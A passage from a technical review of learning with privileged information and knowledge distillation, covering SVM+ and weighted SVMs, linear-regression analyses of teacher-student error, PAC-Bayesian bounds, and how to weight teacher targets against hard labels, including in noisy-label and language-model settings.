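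The student gained more as the training set grew, and with 192 examples it closed almost 70% of the gap between an SVM on x and an SVM on z. Even in the best case, the SVM on z made half as many errors as the student. The experiment also lacks a control in which the student receives 116 extra features that are predicted from x but unrelated to the second camera.

### SVM+ as a way of weighting examples

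Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2014), in *Learning Using Privileged Information: SVM+ and Weighted SVM*, asked what z changes in the solution. They compared SVM+ with a weighted SVM, an older method that gives each example i its own slack penalty $c_i$ instead of a common penalty C. Each $c_i$ also limits example i's influence.

In SVM+, the limit on example i is C plus an adjustment that depends on z, and the adjustments add up to zero. So z only redistributes a fixed total weight among the training examples. A weighted SVM with the same limits therefore finds the same boundary, as Lapin and colleagues prove for every SVM+ solution. They also reran the experiment with handwritten fives and eights, and got identical classifiers after copying over the offset b, which the weighted SVM doesn't always determine uniquely.

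The reverse is not true, because SVM+ can redistribute weight in only one direction. Its optimality conditions imply

$$\sum_i (c_i - C)\,\xi_i = \gamma\|v\|^2 \ge 0,$$

so on balance the extra weight goes to examples with more slack. In the biopsy example, the clear image that falls short can end up with the weight of its whole group, 100C, while the other 99 have none.

Lapin and colleagues give a three-point example of what this excludes. The inputs are 1, 2 and 3, with labels +1, −1 and +1 and weights 4, 6 and 2. The weighted SVM finds f(x) = 3 − 2x, which classifies the first two points correctly and misclassifies the third. No choice of z, C or γ makes SVM+ return this rule, because the only point with slack has a below-average weight. Yet an obvious way to use a pathologist's doubts about an example is to reduce its weight. The restriction matters less when many examples clear the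 margin easily, because their weights can be lowered to zero to help satisfy the inequality without moving the boundary.

They don't conclude that the weighted SVM is the better method, because someone has to find its weights, whereas SVM+ computes them from z. As an alternative, they had three people rate how clearly each of the 100 training digits was a five or an eight, and turned the ratings into weights. This helped with small training sets but less with larger ones. After they added shifted copies of the digits, the result was roughly comparable to SVM+ with the poetic descriptions. They also point out that the original experiment used a validation set so large that the choice of settings was close to optimal. This favours SVM+, which has four settings to choose, and in practice most of those labelled digits would have been used for training. Vapnik and Izmailov's 2015 paper doesn't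 address these points.

### Random features as z

In *Exploring some practical issues of SVM+*, Serra-Toro, Traver and Pla (2014) asked whether the privileged information is really what helps. They reportedly got the same results when they gave SVM+ random features in place of z.

The objective shows how this could happen. Suppose the kernel on z is so narrow that each example resembles only itself. The slack function can then take any value on any training example, and SVM+ minimises

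$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\sum_i(\xi_i-\bar{\xi})^2,$$

where $\bar{\xi}$ is the average slack. The contents of z have disappeared from the formula. What remains is an ordinary SVM with an additional penalty on uneven slack, and with γ tuned on a validation set it may well beat the plain version. A comparison between SVM+ and an SVM therefore can't establish that z was useful. It needs a third model, SVM+ with random z and the same tuning. The slides on proteins compare only SVM+, an SVM on x and an SVM on z, and they credit the improvement to both the three-dimensional structures and the new algorithm. A drop from 43.3% to 6.7% seems too large for a change of penalty alone, but without the random control the two contributions can't be separated.

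## Why should a better-informed teacher help?

Privileged information can help only when examples are scarce. Lopez-Paz and colleagues explain this benefit with an inequality about learning rates, but they assume the most important step in the argument. In linear regression, which is simple enough to calculate the student's error exactly, distillation helps a great deal in some settings and changes nothing in others.

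### The rate argument

The argument sets λ = 1 and compares the error on new cases, R, of the student $f_s$, the teacher $f_t$ and the true function f. Lopez-Paz and colleagues assume that:

- the student, learning from hard labels, has an error above that of f by at most order $|F_s|/\sqrt{n} + \varepsilon_s$, which is the slow rate;
- the teacher learns at the fast rate, with an excess error of order $|F_t|/n + \varepsilon_t$;
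- the student learns to match the teacher with a gap of order $|F_s|/n^{\alpha} + \varepsilon_l$, where α lies between 1/2 and 1.

$|F_s|$ and $|F_t|$ measure how flexible the two model classes are. Each ε is an approximation error, which remains however many examples there are because no model in the class fits perfectly. Adding the teacher's bound to the bound on matching the teacher gives

$$R(f_s)-R(f)\;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{|F_s|+|F_t|}{n^{\alpha}}\right)+\varepsilon_l+\varepsilon_t.$$

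Distillation has the better guarantee if its bound is smaller than the student's own, $O(|F_s|/\sqrt{n})+\varepsilon_s$. For example, ignoring constants and approximation errors, a student class of size 50 with 10,000 examples has a bound of 0.5 without a teacher. Adding a teacher class of size 1 lowers the bound to 0.0051 if α = 1, but raises it slightly to 0.51 if α = 1/2.

Nearly everything depends on α, which Lopez-Paz and colleagues don't derive. They believe α is generally above 1/2 because a soft target gives a real number for every class, while a hard label only names one. Provodin and colleagues object that this is a strong requirement and hard to satisfy in general. The amount of information in a target also seems to be the wrong measure, because a z-only teacher whose z is unrelated to x gives a real number for every class too, and its soft targets are useless to the student.

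The teacher's fast rate is also an assumption. It is plausible when z nearly determines the label, as the protein structures did in Vapnik's experiment, but less plausible when z is only a few signals about a shopper.

The term $\varepsilon_l$ can also be large. If z contains information that x lacks, the teacher can predict better than any function of x, and the student's resulting shortfall counts as approximation error. In the bit-string example from *PAST*, the teacher always succeeds, and $\varepsilon_l$ is as large as the student's entire disadvantage.

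Even if all the assumptions hold, the inequality compares two upper bounds on the error, and a student trained without the teacher may do much better than its bound. In linear regression with squared error, for example, the baseline's excess error already falls as 1/n, so any help from the teacher must come from something other than a faster rate.

### A teacher with one number to estimate

Suppose x has d independent standard normal features and the label is y = w·x + e, where e is noise with variance σ². Let z be the noiseless signal, w·x. This is the regression version of the earlier simulation in which z gave each example's position relative to the true boundary.

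The baseline estimates w by least squares. Its expected squared error, summed over the coefficients, is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat w - w\|^2=\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n-d-1}.$$

For these inputs, this is also the average squared error that the wrong coefficients add to a prediction on a new example. With d = 50, n = 200 and σ² = 1, it is 50/149, or about 0.34.

The teacher sees only z and fits y ≈ bz. The right value of b is 1, and the teacher's estimate $\hat b$ will be slightly off. Its soft target for example i is $\hat b z_i = \hat b\,(w\cdot x_i)$, which is an exact linear function of $x_i$ with no noise. The student has 200 noiseless equations for 50 unknowns, so it recovers $\hat b w$ perfectly. The only error left is the teacher's error in b, scaled by the length of w:

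$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat b w - w\|^2=\|w\|^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_i z_i^2}\right]=\frac{\sigma^2}{n-2}.$$

The last step holds because each $z_i$ is normal with variance ‖w‖². With 200 examples the student's error is 1/198, or about 0.005, which is 66 times smaller than the baseline's.

The baseline has to average out the label noise for 50 coefficients, while the teacher does it for only one number. If z consisted of the k regular features that matter, and the other coefficients were zero, the same reasoning would give an error of kσ²/(n − k − 1), or about 0.015 for three relevant features out of 50. This supports the rate argument's condition that the teacher's class should be small, but the mechanism doesn't need α, because both errors fall as 1/n. With 2,000 examples, the baseline's error would be 0.026 and the single-number teacher's 0.0005, so the ratio would be similar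 but the possible improvement much smaller.

The student also inherits the teacher's omissions. Suppose z omits one of the 50 features, whose coefficient is 0.6. At λ = 1, the student will give that feature a coefficient of zero, which adds 0.36 to the squared error. The total is about 0.37, which is worse than the baseline, even though z still contains the contributions of the other 49 features. In the rate argument, this added error would be part of $\varepsilon_t$.

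### Variance that z explains away

Yang and colleagues analyse the opposite case, in which z is independent of x and the student can't predict any part of it. The label is

$$y = w\cdot x + v\cdot z + e.$$

From the student's side, v·z is just more noise, with variance ‖v‖². The baseline's error is therefore d(σ² + ‖v‖²)/(n − d − 1).

They fit an x-and-z teacher to n labelled examples, and the student regresses its targets for those and for m unlabelled ones on x, again with λ = 1. Their first theorem puts the student's error at roughly

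$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{d\,\|v\|^2}{n+m}.$$

As in the baseline, the noise e averages out over only the n labelled examples, but the variation due to z now averages out over all n + m, because the teacher can estimate v·z for any example that has z. With very many unlabelled examples, the second term disappears, and the student learns almost as if z had never affected the labels.

Each privileged feature also has a cost, because the teacher has to estimate its coefficient. In their second theorem, the teacher sees only k of the privileged features. Write $v_z$ for the coefficients of those k, and $\tau^2=\sigma^2+\|v\|^2-\|v_z\|^2$ for the variance that the teacher can't explain. The student's error is then

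$$\frac{d\,\tau^2}{n-d-k-1}+\frac{d\,\|v_z\|^2}{n+m-d-1},$$

plus a remainder of order 1/(nm), which they ignore. In their simulation, σ was 15, so the noise variance was 225, and the privileged coefficients were 10, 9, and so on down to 1. The table applies the formula to these values with 10 regular features, 50 labelled examples and 500 unlabelled ones.

| Privileged features the teacher sees | Unexplained variance τ² | First term | Second term | Student's error |
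|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 610 | 156.4 | 0 | 156 |
| 5 | 280 | 82.4 | 6.1 | 88 |
| 8 | 230 | 74.2 | 7.1 | 81 |
| 10 | 225 | 77.6 | 7.1 | 85 |

The first five features almost halve the error, and the next three lower it a little more, but the last two raise it. Their coefficients are 2 and 1, so they reduce the unexplained variance by only 5, from 230 to 225, or about 2%. But the teacher has to estimate two more coefficients from the same 50 labels, which lowers the denominator of the first term from 31 to 29 and raises the term by about 7%.

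By the same formula, adding another privileged feature lowers the first term only if the feature's squared coefficient is greater than τ²/(n − d − k − 1), evaluated before the feature is added. With seven features, this threshold is 7.5. The eighth feature has a squared coefficient of 9, so adding it lowers the first term slightly. The threshold for the ninth is 7.4, but its squared coefficient is only 4, so adding it does not.

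Yang and colleagues use this result to explain why the most predictive privileged signals didn't produce the best students in their ranking experiments. The explanation doesn't quite fit. The formula penalises the number of privileged features, but with that number fixed, a z that explains more of the variance always lowers the student's error. In one of their experiments, z was a single signal, and the student eventually got worse as they made it steadily more predictive, which the linear formula doesn't explain.

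### No unlabelled examples, no gain

With no unlabelled examples (m = 0) and all ten privileged features, the formula gives 77.6 + 98.7 = 176, which is worse than the baseline's 156. Provodin and colleagues make the same substitution in their appendix, which is why they find a slight increase in variance. But the increase isn't real, because with least squares throughout, the student and the baseline have identical coefficients on every dataset when m = 0.

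To prove it, collect the regular features of the labelled examples in a matrix X and the privileged features in a matrix Z, with one row per example. Least squares projects the labels onto the space spanned by the columns of the inputs. Let P be the projection onto the columns of X and Z together, so the teacher's predictions are Py. The student regresses these on X, and its coefficients are

$$\hat w_s=(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}P\,y.$$

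The columns of X already lie in the space that P projects onto, so PX = X. Since P is symmetric, it follows that $X^{\top}P = X^{\top}$, and

$$\hat w_s=(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}y,$$

which is the baseline.

The teacher removes only its residual, y − Py, from the labels. Least squares makes this residual exactly uncorrelated with every regular feature in the sample, so removing it does not change a regression on x. This holds whatever z contains. It also holds for every λ, since blending the teacher's targets with the hard labels averages two problems that have the same solution.

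The identity extends to classification. A logistic regression fitted without regularisation satisfies $\sum_i x_i (y_i - p_i) = 0$, where $p_i$ is its predicted probability. If the teacher is such a model with x among its inputs, replacing $y_i$ with the teacher's $p_i$ leaves the student's equations unchanged. At T = 1 the student therefore matches the baseline, as long as a solution exists. The identity no longer holds with a higher temperature, regularisation, early stopping or a neural network. Distillation may well help in those cases, but self-distillation can too, so the self-distillation control matters more.

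Both calculations drop the term for the teacher's error in the coefficients of z, which chance correlations between z and x carry into the student. Yang and colleagues treat this term as negligible, which is reasonable when m is large. Provodin and colleagues do the same at m = 0 because the term is of order 1/n², but the loss they report is also of order 1/n². In the example with ten privileged features, the apparent loss is about 20, and the missing term cancels it exactly.

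If we keep every term, the student's gain over the baseline for any m is

$$d\left(\frac{1}{n-d-1}-\frac{1}{n+m-d-1}\right)\left(\|v_z\|^2-\frac{k\,\tau^2}{n-d-k-1}\right).$$

The first bracket is zero without unlabelled examples and grows as they are added. The second is the variance that z explains minus the teacher's expected squared error in estimating the coefficients of z. If the teacher's estimates are poor enough to make the second bracket negative, the student gets worse as unlabelled examples are added. For the example in the table, the exact errors are 80 with eight privileged features and 83 with all ten, so the order doesn't change.

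In this example, z is useful even without unlabelled data, but least-squares distillation then fails to pass the benefit on to the student. The student's coefficients are always the teacher's coefficients on x plus a correction for how z appears to vary with x. Since z is independent of x, the correct correction is zero, but the student estimates it from the data, and unlabelled examples make this estimate more accurate. Someone who knew that z was independent of x could skip the correction and use only the teacher's coefficients on x. With all ten privileged features and only the 50 labelled examples, this would give an error of 78, about half the baseline's. But a hospital or a shop will rarely know that its privileged information is unrelated to its regular features, and would usually want the two to be related.

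### When z lies between x and y

The identity didn't apply to the small teacher because it didn't see x. If x had been among its inputs, all 50 coefficients would have had to be estimated again, and the student would have gone back to 0.34. Leaving x out of the teacher also lets Karlsson and colleagues prove a gain without any unlabelled examples.

Their z is a series of measurements taken before the outcome. They assume each measurement depends linearly on the one before it, with Gaussian noise, and that the outcome depends only on the last one. Their method fits a regression for each step and multiplies the results. With one intermediate measurement, the method is exactly generalized distillation with a z-only teacher at λ = 1. The teacher learns how y depends on z, and the student fits the teacher's predictions from x.

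They prove that this estimator's variance is never higher than that of least squares on x and y. For example, let x, z and y be single numbers, where x has variance 1, z is x plus noise of variance 1, and y is z plus further noise of variance 1. In large samples, the variance of the estimated effect of x on y is about 2/n for the baseline and about 1.5/n for the student. The student's variance is lower because z varies more than x, which helps the teacher learn the step from z to y.

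The gain comes from the assumption that x affects y only through z. If it is false, the student is biased, as with the z-only teacher that ignored the price of the item. If it is true, the hard labels only add noise. For a student that blends the two estimates with teacher weight λ, Karlsson and colleagues derive a variance that in this notation is

$$(1-\lambda)^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\text{baseline}}+\big[1-(1-\lambda)^2\big]\,\mathrm{Var}_{\lambda=1}.$$

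At λ = 0.5, the student therefore already has three quarters of the possible reduction.

*Efficient learning of nonlinear prediction models with time-series privileged information* (2022) extends the result to measurements that are nonlinear functions of a hidden state, where the state itself evolves linearly. If the learner has a fixed representation that matches the hidden state up to a linear transformation, the method with z is never worse on average than least squares on that representation. This is a strong baseline because least squares is then the best unbiased estimator that doesn't use z. But the guarantee doesn't cover finding the representation, which is a necessary first step in practice.

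### Bounds that cover any algorithm

Linear models are a narrow basis for a theory of deep networks, and two papers from 2026 aim to be more general. In the first, Bokov and colleagues separate the potential of z from its realization. They use PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds the error of a learner that spreads its weight over many candidate models. The bound depends on the average training error and on how far this weighting has moved from a prior fixed before the learner sees the data.

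The learner with the lowest bound multiplies each model's prior weight by $e^{-\beta r(h)}$, where r(h) is the model's training error and β sets how strongly errors count. Its bound depends on the data only through the prior average of $e^{-\beta r(h)}$. The potential of z can be measured by a quantity G, which is the logarithm of this average for models that see x and z, minus the same logarithm for models that see x alone. If G is positive, the model that always has z has the lower bound.

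An invented example shows how G balances accuracy against complexity. Suppose 100 rules for classifying biopsy images are equally likely in advance. The best has a training error of 0.2, the others are much worse, and β is 50. The logarithm is then about −50 × 0.2 − log 100 = −14.6. Now suppose that each rule comes in 100 versions that use the report in different ways, and that the best of these 10,000 versions has an error of 0.1. The logarithm is then −50 × 0.1 − log 10,000 = −14.2, so G is 0.4 and the report looks worthwhile. With 10,000 versions of each rule and the same lowest error, the logarithm would be −18.8, and the added complexity would outweigh the reduction in error.

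Bokov and colleagues also give a condition under which a student without z would have a lower bound than the baseline, but the condition can never hold under their own assumptions. Both bounds concern models that take only x, with the same prior and training data. One of their lemmas shows that the baseline's weights already achieve the lowest bound of any weights on such models, including the student's. The bound depends on an x-only model's training error and its distance from the prior, and z changes neither. So their theory can show that z could help, but not that a student gets this benefit. A prior that depends on z might avoid this problem, but they leave data-dependent priors to future work.

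Their experiments test G as a diagnostic instead. In one, the task was to estimate two overlapping clusters from eight points, and z was the cluster each point came from. Across different amounts of overlap, G had a correlation of 0.91 with the improvement in fit on test data. However, G can't be positive in this experiment, because the probability of a point together with its cluster is never higher than the probability of the point alone. A rule that required a positive G would therefore have rejected z every time, even though the size of G was informative.

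In the other experiment, a classifier learned a circular boundary from 50 examples whose labels were unreliable near the edge, and z was a noisy measure of closeness to the edge. As Bokov and colleagues added noise to z, G and the gain in accuracy fell towards zero together. They acknowledge that the losses in both experiments are unbounded, while the theory requires losses between 0 and 1. Both experiments also use models that can drop z without any change to what they learned, so neither tests the transfer from teacher to student. To apply the theory to generalized distillation, one would first have to replace its single trained student with a weighted distribution over students.

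The other paper, *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (Ding and Akoglu, 2026), studies models that learn from many synthetic tables and then make predictions on a new table without further training. Here z is a description of the program that generated each synthetic table, and real tables have no such description. The student learns to reconstruct an encoding of the program from the table rather than match soft targets, and during training the reconstruction gradually replaces the real encoding. In the main experiment, this model needed 900 training passes to reach the loss that the baseline reached after 1,500.

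Their theory is less convincing than this result. They assume that some teacher with z does at least as well as the best ordinary model, and that for every such teacher there is an ordinary model whose loss is no higher on any input. Together, these assumptions imply that no teacher beats the best ordinary model. Yet their theorem concludes that z strictly lowers the achievable error. The proof compares a predictor that knows the generating program with one that has to infer it from the table. This comparison concerns the potential of z, since the model has no description of the program when it runs on real data. A companion theorem covers summary statistics of the table, which the model can also use after training. Its proof requires every ordinary model to be worse than the teacher by a fixed amount, which contradicts the second assumption.

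For learning from limited data, Ding and Akoglu add up the same kinds of bounds as Lopez-Paz and colleagues did in 2015. They too assume that the teacher learns faster than the slow rate and that the student can match the teacher faster than the slow rate.

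## How much should the student trust the teacher over the true labels?

Most of the theory sets λ = 1, which removes the hard labels from the student's loss. In practice, people usually mix the teacher's signal with the hard labels, and anyone copying a published mixture has to check which term the weight applies to. Yang and colleagues use α for the weight on the hard labels, so their α = 0.2 means λ = 0.8. *Privileged Information for Modeling Affect In The Wild* (Makantasis, Melhart and colleagues, 2021) uses α for the weight on the teacher, so its α = 0.2 means λ = 0.2. Confusing the two can change accuracy substantially. In one of that paper's experiments, the student reached 56.4% accuracy at λ = 0.2 and 73.5% at λ = 0.8.

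### Arousal in two video games

Makantasis and colleagues wanted to predict a player's arousal (tension or excitement, as opposed to boredom or calm) from game footage alone. In a laboratory they could also record heart rate, skin conductance and a log of game events (telemetry), but players at home would not supply these. The footage was x, and the telemetry and physiological signals were z.

Twenty-five people wore a sensor wristband and played two games twice each, a fast one called Survival Shooter (up to 60 seconds) and a slower puzzle called Space Maze (up to 90 seconds). After each round, the player traced their own arousal over a recording of the game. The researchers cut the recordings into windows of 1, 3 or 5 seconds, starting a new one every half second. They labelled a window "high" or "low" if its average arousal was clearly above or below the session average, and dropped the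 rest. This left roughly 3,000 windows for Survival Shooter and 4,000 for Space Maze.

The teacher was a small network that saw only z, which consisted of 23 telemetry features, such as enemies appearing, and four physiological features. The student was a convolutional network that saw only the frames. The experiment used no temperature scaling (T = 1). Each figure below is the average accuracy in percent over five-fold cross-validation, which kept the test players out of the training set.

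| | Shooter, 1 s | Shooter, 3 s | Shooter, 5 s | Maze, 1 s | Maze, 3 s | Maze, 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commoner class | 52.5 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.3 |
| Teacher | 70.0 | 68.8 | 73.4 | 71.9 | 73.3 | 70.8 |
| Student, λ = 0.2 | 67.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 | 75.6 | 66.0 | 56.4 |
| Student, λ = 0.5 | 71.2 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 74.8 | 75.1 | 62.9 |
| Student, λ = 0.8 | 68.5 | 70.2 | 74.3 | 76.4 | 70.1 | 73.5 |

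In Space Maze, λ made almost no difference with 1-second windows, but with 5-second windows it determined whether the student matched its teacher or did little better than guessing.

Overfitting may explain part of this. The frames of a window enter the student as separate input channels, so longer windows give it more inputs to fit. Longer windows also overlap more. Neighbouring 5-second windows share 90% of their footage, so the 3,967 windows in the last column contain about as much distinct footage as 400 separate ones. The teacher has 27 inputs at every window length, and its accuracy on Space Maze stays between 70.8% and 73.3%. Its soft targets may therefore have kept the student from memorising the hard labels.

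But chance probably explains part of it. At λ = 0.2 the student is close to a pixels-only model, the no-privilege baseline. Makantasis and colleagues report that the baseline's accuracy varied less with window length in Space Maze than in Survival Shooter, which is hard to reconcile with the student's accuracy falling from 75.6% to 56.4% at λ = 0.2. With 400 separate windows, an accuracy of 74% has a standard error of about two points, and differences between players and between random starting weights add further uncertainty.

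Makantasis and colleagues emphasise that for every window length, the student outperforms its teacher at some value of λ. The best student in each column averages 74.1%, against 71.4% for the teacher. However, this compares the highest of three noisy figures with a single one. If the three students were equally good and each figure had a random error of three points, the highest would exceed their true accuracy by about 2.5 points on average. With λ fixed, the students average 66.1% at λ = 0.2, 71.6% at 0.5 and 72.2% at 0.8. The student at λ = 0.2 is the worst of the three in five of the six columns, so there is decent evidence against a low λ, but no clear difference between 0.5 and 0.8.

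The researchers then took the student with the best λ in each column and compared it with other models, repeating the cross-validation three times with new splits. Using new splits is better than reusing the same figures, but they contain the same 25 players, so the test players had already helped to choose λ. The student beat the pixels-only model at every window length in Space Maze, and on average in Survival Shooter. It came close to a model that kept all the signals at test time, and beat it in two of the six settings. The researchers acknowledge that the pixels-only model did equally well in some settings.

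The pixels-only model had no λ to tune, so it got one attempt while the student got three. There was also no self-distillation control, so the gain could come from soft targets in general rather than from the telemetry and physiology. The study gives reasonable evidence that λ can matter a lot on a small dataset, but it is a poor guide to choosing λ.

### A curve that looks flat

By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that their student ranked documents about equally well over a wide range of λ on a Yahoo collection of search queries. But they note that the teacher's term in the loss was about 20 times larger than the hard-label term, so a small λ still gave the teacher most of the weight.

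The teacher's actual share of the loss in that case is 20λ/(20λ + 1 − λ):

| λ | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's share of the loss | 51% | 69% | 95% | 99% |

Students trained with λ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 all learn mainly from the teacher. When Yang and colleagues corrected for the scale of the two loss terms, the student did best only where the teacher's term dominated.

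They attribute the difference in scale to the teacher's predictions being much denser than the labels. Only 2.5% of the training queries had a positive label, and the method treats the rest as unlabelled, so the teacher's term covers about 40 times as many queries as the label term. The size of a loss is only a rough measure of its influence, though, because cross-entropy against a soft target includes the target's own entropy, which the student can't reduce and which doesn't affect training.

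In the arousal study, every window had a label and both loss terms averaged over the same windows, so λ = 0.2 did give the teacher less than half the weight. Makantasis and colleagues used a Kullback–Leibler divergence for the teacher's term, which contains no such fixed entropy. Because they put the student's prediction first in the divergence, the blended-target identity doesn't hold for their loss. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, since students in both did better when the teacher had at least half the weight.

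A curve can also be flat because the teacher has memorised its training labels. Its soft targets are then almost the same as the hard labels, so every λ gives the student almost the same target. Comparing the teacher's accuracy on the student's training examples with its accuracy on new ones will show whether this has happened.

### What the hard labels are good for

Much of the theory about λ comes from ordinary distillation, where the teacher and the student see the same input. In *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks*, Ji and Zhu (2020) analyse very wide networks, which behave approximately like linear models on a fixed set of features. They find that hard labels have both a drawback and a benefit.

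The drawback of hard labels is that they make the student's target harder to learn. A teacher's probability usually passes smoothly through 0.5 at the boundary between two classes, whereas the hard label jumps from 0 to 1. At T = 1 and λ = 0.8, the blended target jumps from 0.4 to 0.6 at the boundary, and at λ = 0.5 it jumps from 0.25 to 0.75. The jump disappears only at λ = 1. Ji and Zhu measure the difficulty by how fast the size of the student's learned weights grows as they add training examples. With soft targets alone, the growth slows toward zero, so a modest sample determines most of the solution. With hard labels alone, the weights keep growing roughly as the square root of the number of examples. So if the teacher is never wrong, the best choice is λ = 1.

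Hard labels help by correcting the teacher when it is wrong. At T = 1, the blended target gives the recorded class a probability of at least 1 − λ, however bad the teacher's prediction is. Ji and Zhu also calculate that lowering λ slightly from 1 turns the student's weights towards the true solution when the teacher is poor. This stops helping at about the point where the teacher becomes more accurate than the best student trained on hard labels alone. In their experiments with imperfect teachers, including one on CIFAR-10 photographs, λ = 1 was not the best choice.

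This doesn't give a rule for privileged information, such as "use λ = 1 whenever the teacher beats the baseline", as the invented online shop from earlier shows. The z-only teacher predicts purchases exactly as well as the best model that knows only the price, yet its student ranks expensive items above cheap ones whenever λ is above 0.625. A teacher slightly better than the baseline could mislead its student in the same way, because the student learns how the teacher's predictions vary with x, which accuracy doesn't measure.

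This risk is smaller in the arousal study. Its teacher also saw only z, but most of the telemetry records things that are visible on the screen, so the student could learn to recognise the same events. When the teacher sees only z and its signals are not visible in x, the student's loss needs more weight on the hard labels.

### Noisy labels and weights above 1

Hard labels can correct the teacher only if they are right. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, study self-distillation when many labels are wrong. Their setting has no z, so the teacher is also the baseline. They show that the best λ for linear regression rises with label noise and can exceed 1.

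The regression has a ridge penalty, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero by adding μ times the sum of their squares to the squared error. As shown earlier, the student would be identical to the baseline without this penalty. Increasing λ from 0 to 1 makes the student's estimates less sensitive to noise, but biases them further towards zero.

The simplest case has uncorrelated features with equal variance. If the features have unit variance, there are 100 examples and every true coefficient has a squared size of 1, distillation multiplies the baseline's coefficients by

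$$1-\lambda\,\frac{c}{1+c},\qquad c=\frac{\mu}{100}.$$

For μ = 10, the student at λ = 1 has coefficients about 9% smaller than the baseline's. Das and Sanghavi's formula for the best weight then becomes

$$\lambda^*=\frac{(1+c)\,(\sigma^2/\mu-1)}{c\,\sigma^2/\mu+1},$$

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. It gives λ* = 0 for a noise variance of 10, 0.92 for 20 and 1.69 for 30.

In this special case, distillation only makes up for a penalty that is too weak. When the noise variance is 10, a penalty of 10 is already optimal, so distillation doesn't help. When the variance is 30, raising μ to 30 would give the same model as distilling with λ = 1.69. Das and Sanghavi prove that distillation can beat every ridge penalty in other cases, for example when the signal is strongest in the directions where the inputs vary most, but they also construct cases in which it can't. It is therefore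 worth checking whether stronger regularisation of the baseline would achieve the same gain before crediting the teacher.

A weight above 1 on the teacher's prediction gives the recorded label a negative weight. The table shows the student's target probability of cancer for an image whose recorded diagnosis is "cancerous", given three possible teacher predictions.

| Teacher's probability of cancer | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
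|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 | −0.05 |

At λ = 1.5, the target is always further from the recorded label than the teacher's prediction is. This can make sense because the teacher learned from the same label, so its prediction may have moved towards it. Suppose the right probability for the second image is 0.10 and the teacher's prediction has moved a third of the way from there to the recorded 1. The teacher then predicts 0.40, and setting λ = 1.5 brings the target back to 0.10.

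The target in the third row is below zero, so it is not a probability, and the student can reduce the cross-entropy loss without limit by pushing its prediction towards 0. At λ = 1.5, the target is negative whenever the teacher gives the recorded class a probability below one third. Das and Sanghavi penalise large weights in their experiments, which prevents the unlimited decrease in loss. Without such a penalty, using λ above 1 with cross-entropy is risky.

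Their experiments trained a final classification layer on top of frozen, pretrained image networks, after corrupting some training labels. With half the labels replaced at random on Caltech-256 (photographs in 257 classes), the student beat its teacher by 5.2 percentage points at λ = 0.5, 8.5 at λ = 1, 10.0 at λ = 1.5 and 8.6 at λ = 2. With a different pretrained network, the best λ was about 3.5. On the Food-101 photographs, with labels swapped between easily confused classes, λ = 1 and λ = 1.5 performed almost equally well.

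At λ = 1, the gain on Caltech-256 was 8.5 points with half the labels wrong, 6.1 with 30% wrong and 2.5 with 10% wrong. With clean labels the student was no better than its teacher, and on two other datasets it was slightly worse. The penalty on the weights was the same throughout, so some of the gain at high noise may again reflect a penalty too weak for that much noise.

Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, reach a similar conclusion for linear classifiers at λ = 1. They tuned the settings to minimise the true error, which is impossible in practice, so their gains are upper limits for the method in their model. The gain stayed under 0.4% with clean labels but was much larger with noisy ones. With noisy labels, rounding the teacher's probabilities to 0 or 1 often gave about the same gain. They conclude that the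 benefit comes mainly from replacing wrong labels, and that the finer information in the probabilities adds little.

For privileged information, this suggests a high λ when z helps identify wrong labels, as an annotator's identity can. But this is only a reasonable guess, because none of these experiments used z.

### Language models

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested λ at a much larger scale, again in ordinary distillation. They trained language models with 198 million to 2.72 billion parameters on the predictions of teachers with up to 7.75 billion. The student's loss on held-out text changed little for λ above 0.5, and lower values were better only when the teacher was particularly weak. The researchers recommend λ = 1 as a default.

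This fits the results on noise. The hard label for a piece of text is the word that happened to come next, which is often one of many acceptable words. A good teacher's soft target covers all of them, so trusting the teacher may help more on text than on tasks with one right answer per example.

They also varied T from 0.5 to 10, applying it to both the teacher and the student as Hinton and colleagues did. The best value was T = 1 for every model size. Temperatures below 1 did worse, as did temperatures above 3, especially for small students. In Hinton's experiment with handwritten digits, the small network did well at T = 20, probably because a digit classifier usually puts almost all its probability on one answer, whereas a language model often spreads it over several even at T = 1.

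*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila et al., 2026) finds that mixing hard and soft targets consistently beats soft targets alone on reasoning and coding benchmarks. This appears to contradict the advice to use λ = 1, but the paper's hard labels are words sampled from the teacher. Both parts of the loss therefore come from the teacher, and the weight between them doesn't measure trust in the teacher over the true labels.

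Wang and colleagues offer an explanation specific to models that write one word after another. Adding hard labels made the student match the teacher less closely on text the teacher had written, but more closely on text the student had written. At some points, such as a plus or minus sign in a derivation, one wrong choice makes everything after it wrong, and a hard label concentrates the student's probability on the teacher's choice. A soft target preserves the variety at points where several words would do. Wang and colleagues therefore vary the weight with the context, using signals such as the teacher's confidence. Their methods beat the alternatives they tried across seven teacher-student pairs.

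Setting the weight separately for each example could also help with privileged information, since a teacher may be reliable only where z is present or informative. But the rule for setting the weights adds hyperparameters, and there may be too little data to tune them well.

### Choosing the weight after training

For some models it isn't necessary to train a student for every λ. Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even Your Teacher Needs Guidance*, study self-distillation in kernel ridge regression, whose predictions are a linear function of the training targets. Because the target is a blend, the student's prediction is the same blend of two other predictions:

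$$f_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,f_0+\lambda\,f_1,$$

where $f_0$ is the model trained on the hard labels alone and $f_1$ is the one trained on the soft targets alone. The λ with the lowest squared error on a validation set then has a closed form, with sums over the validation examples:

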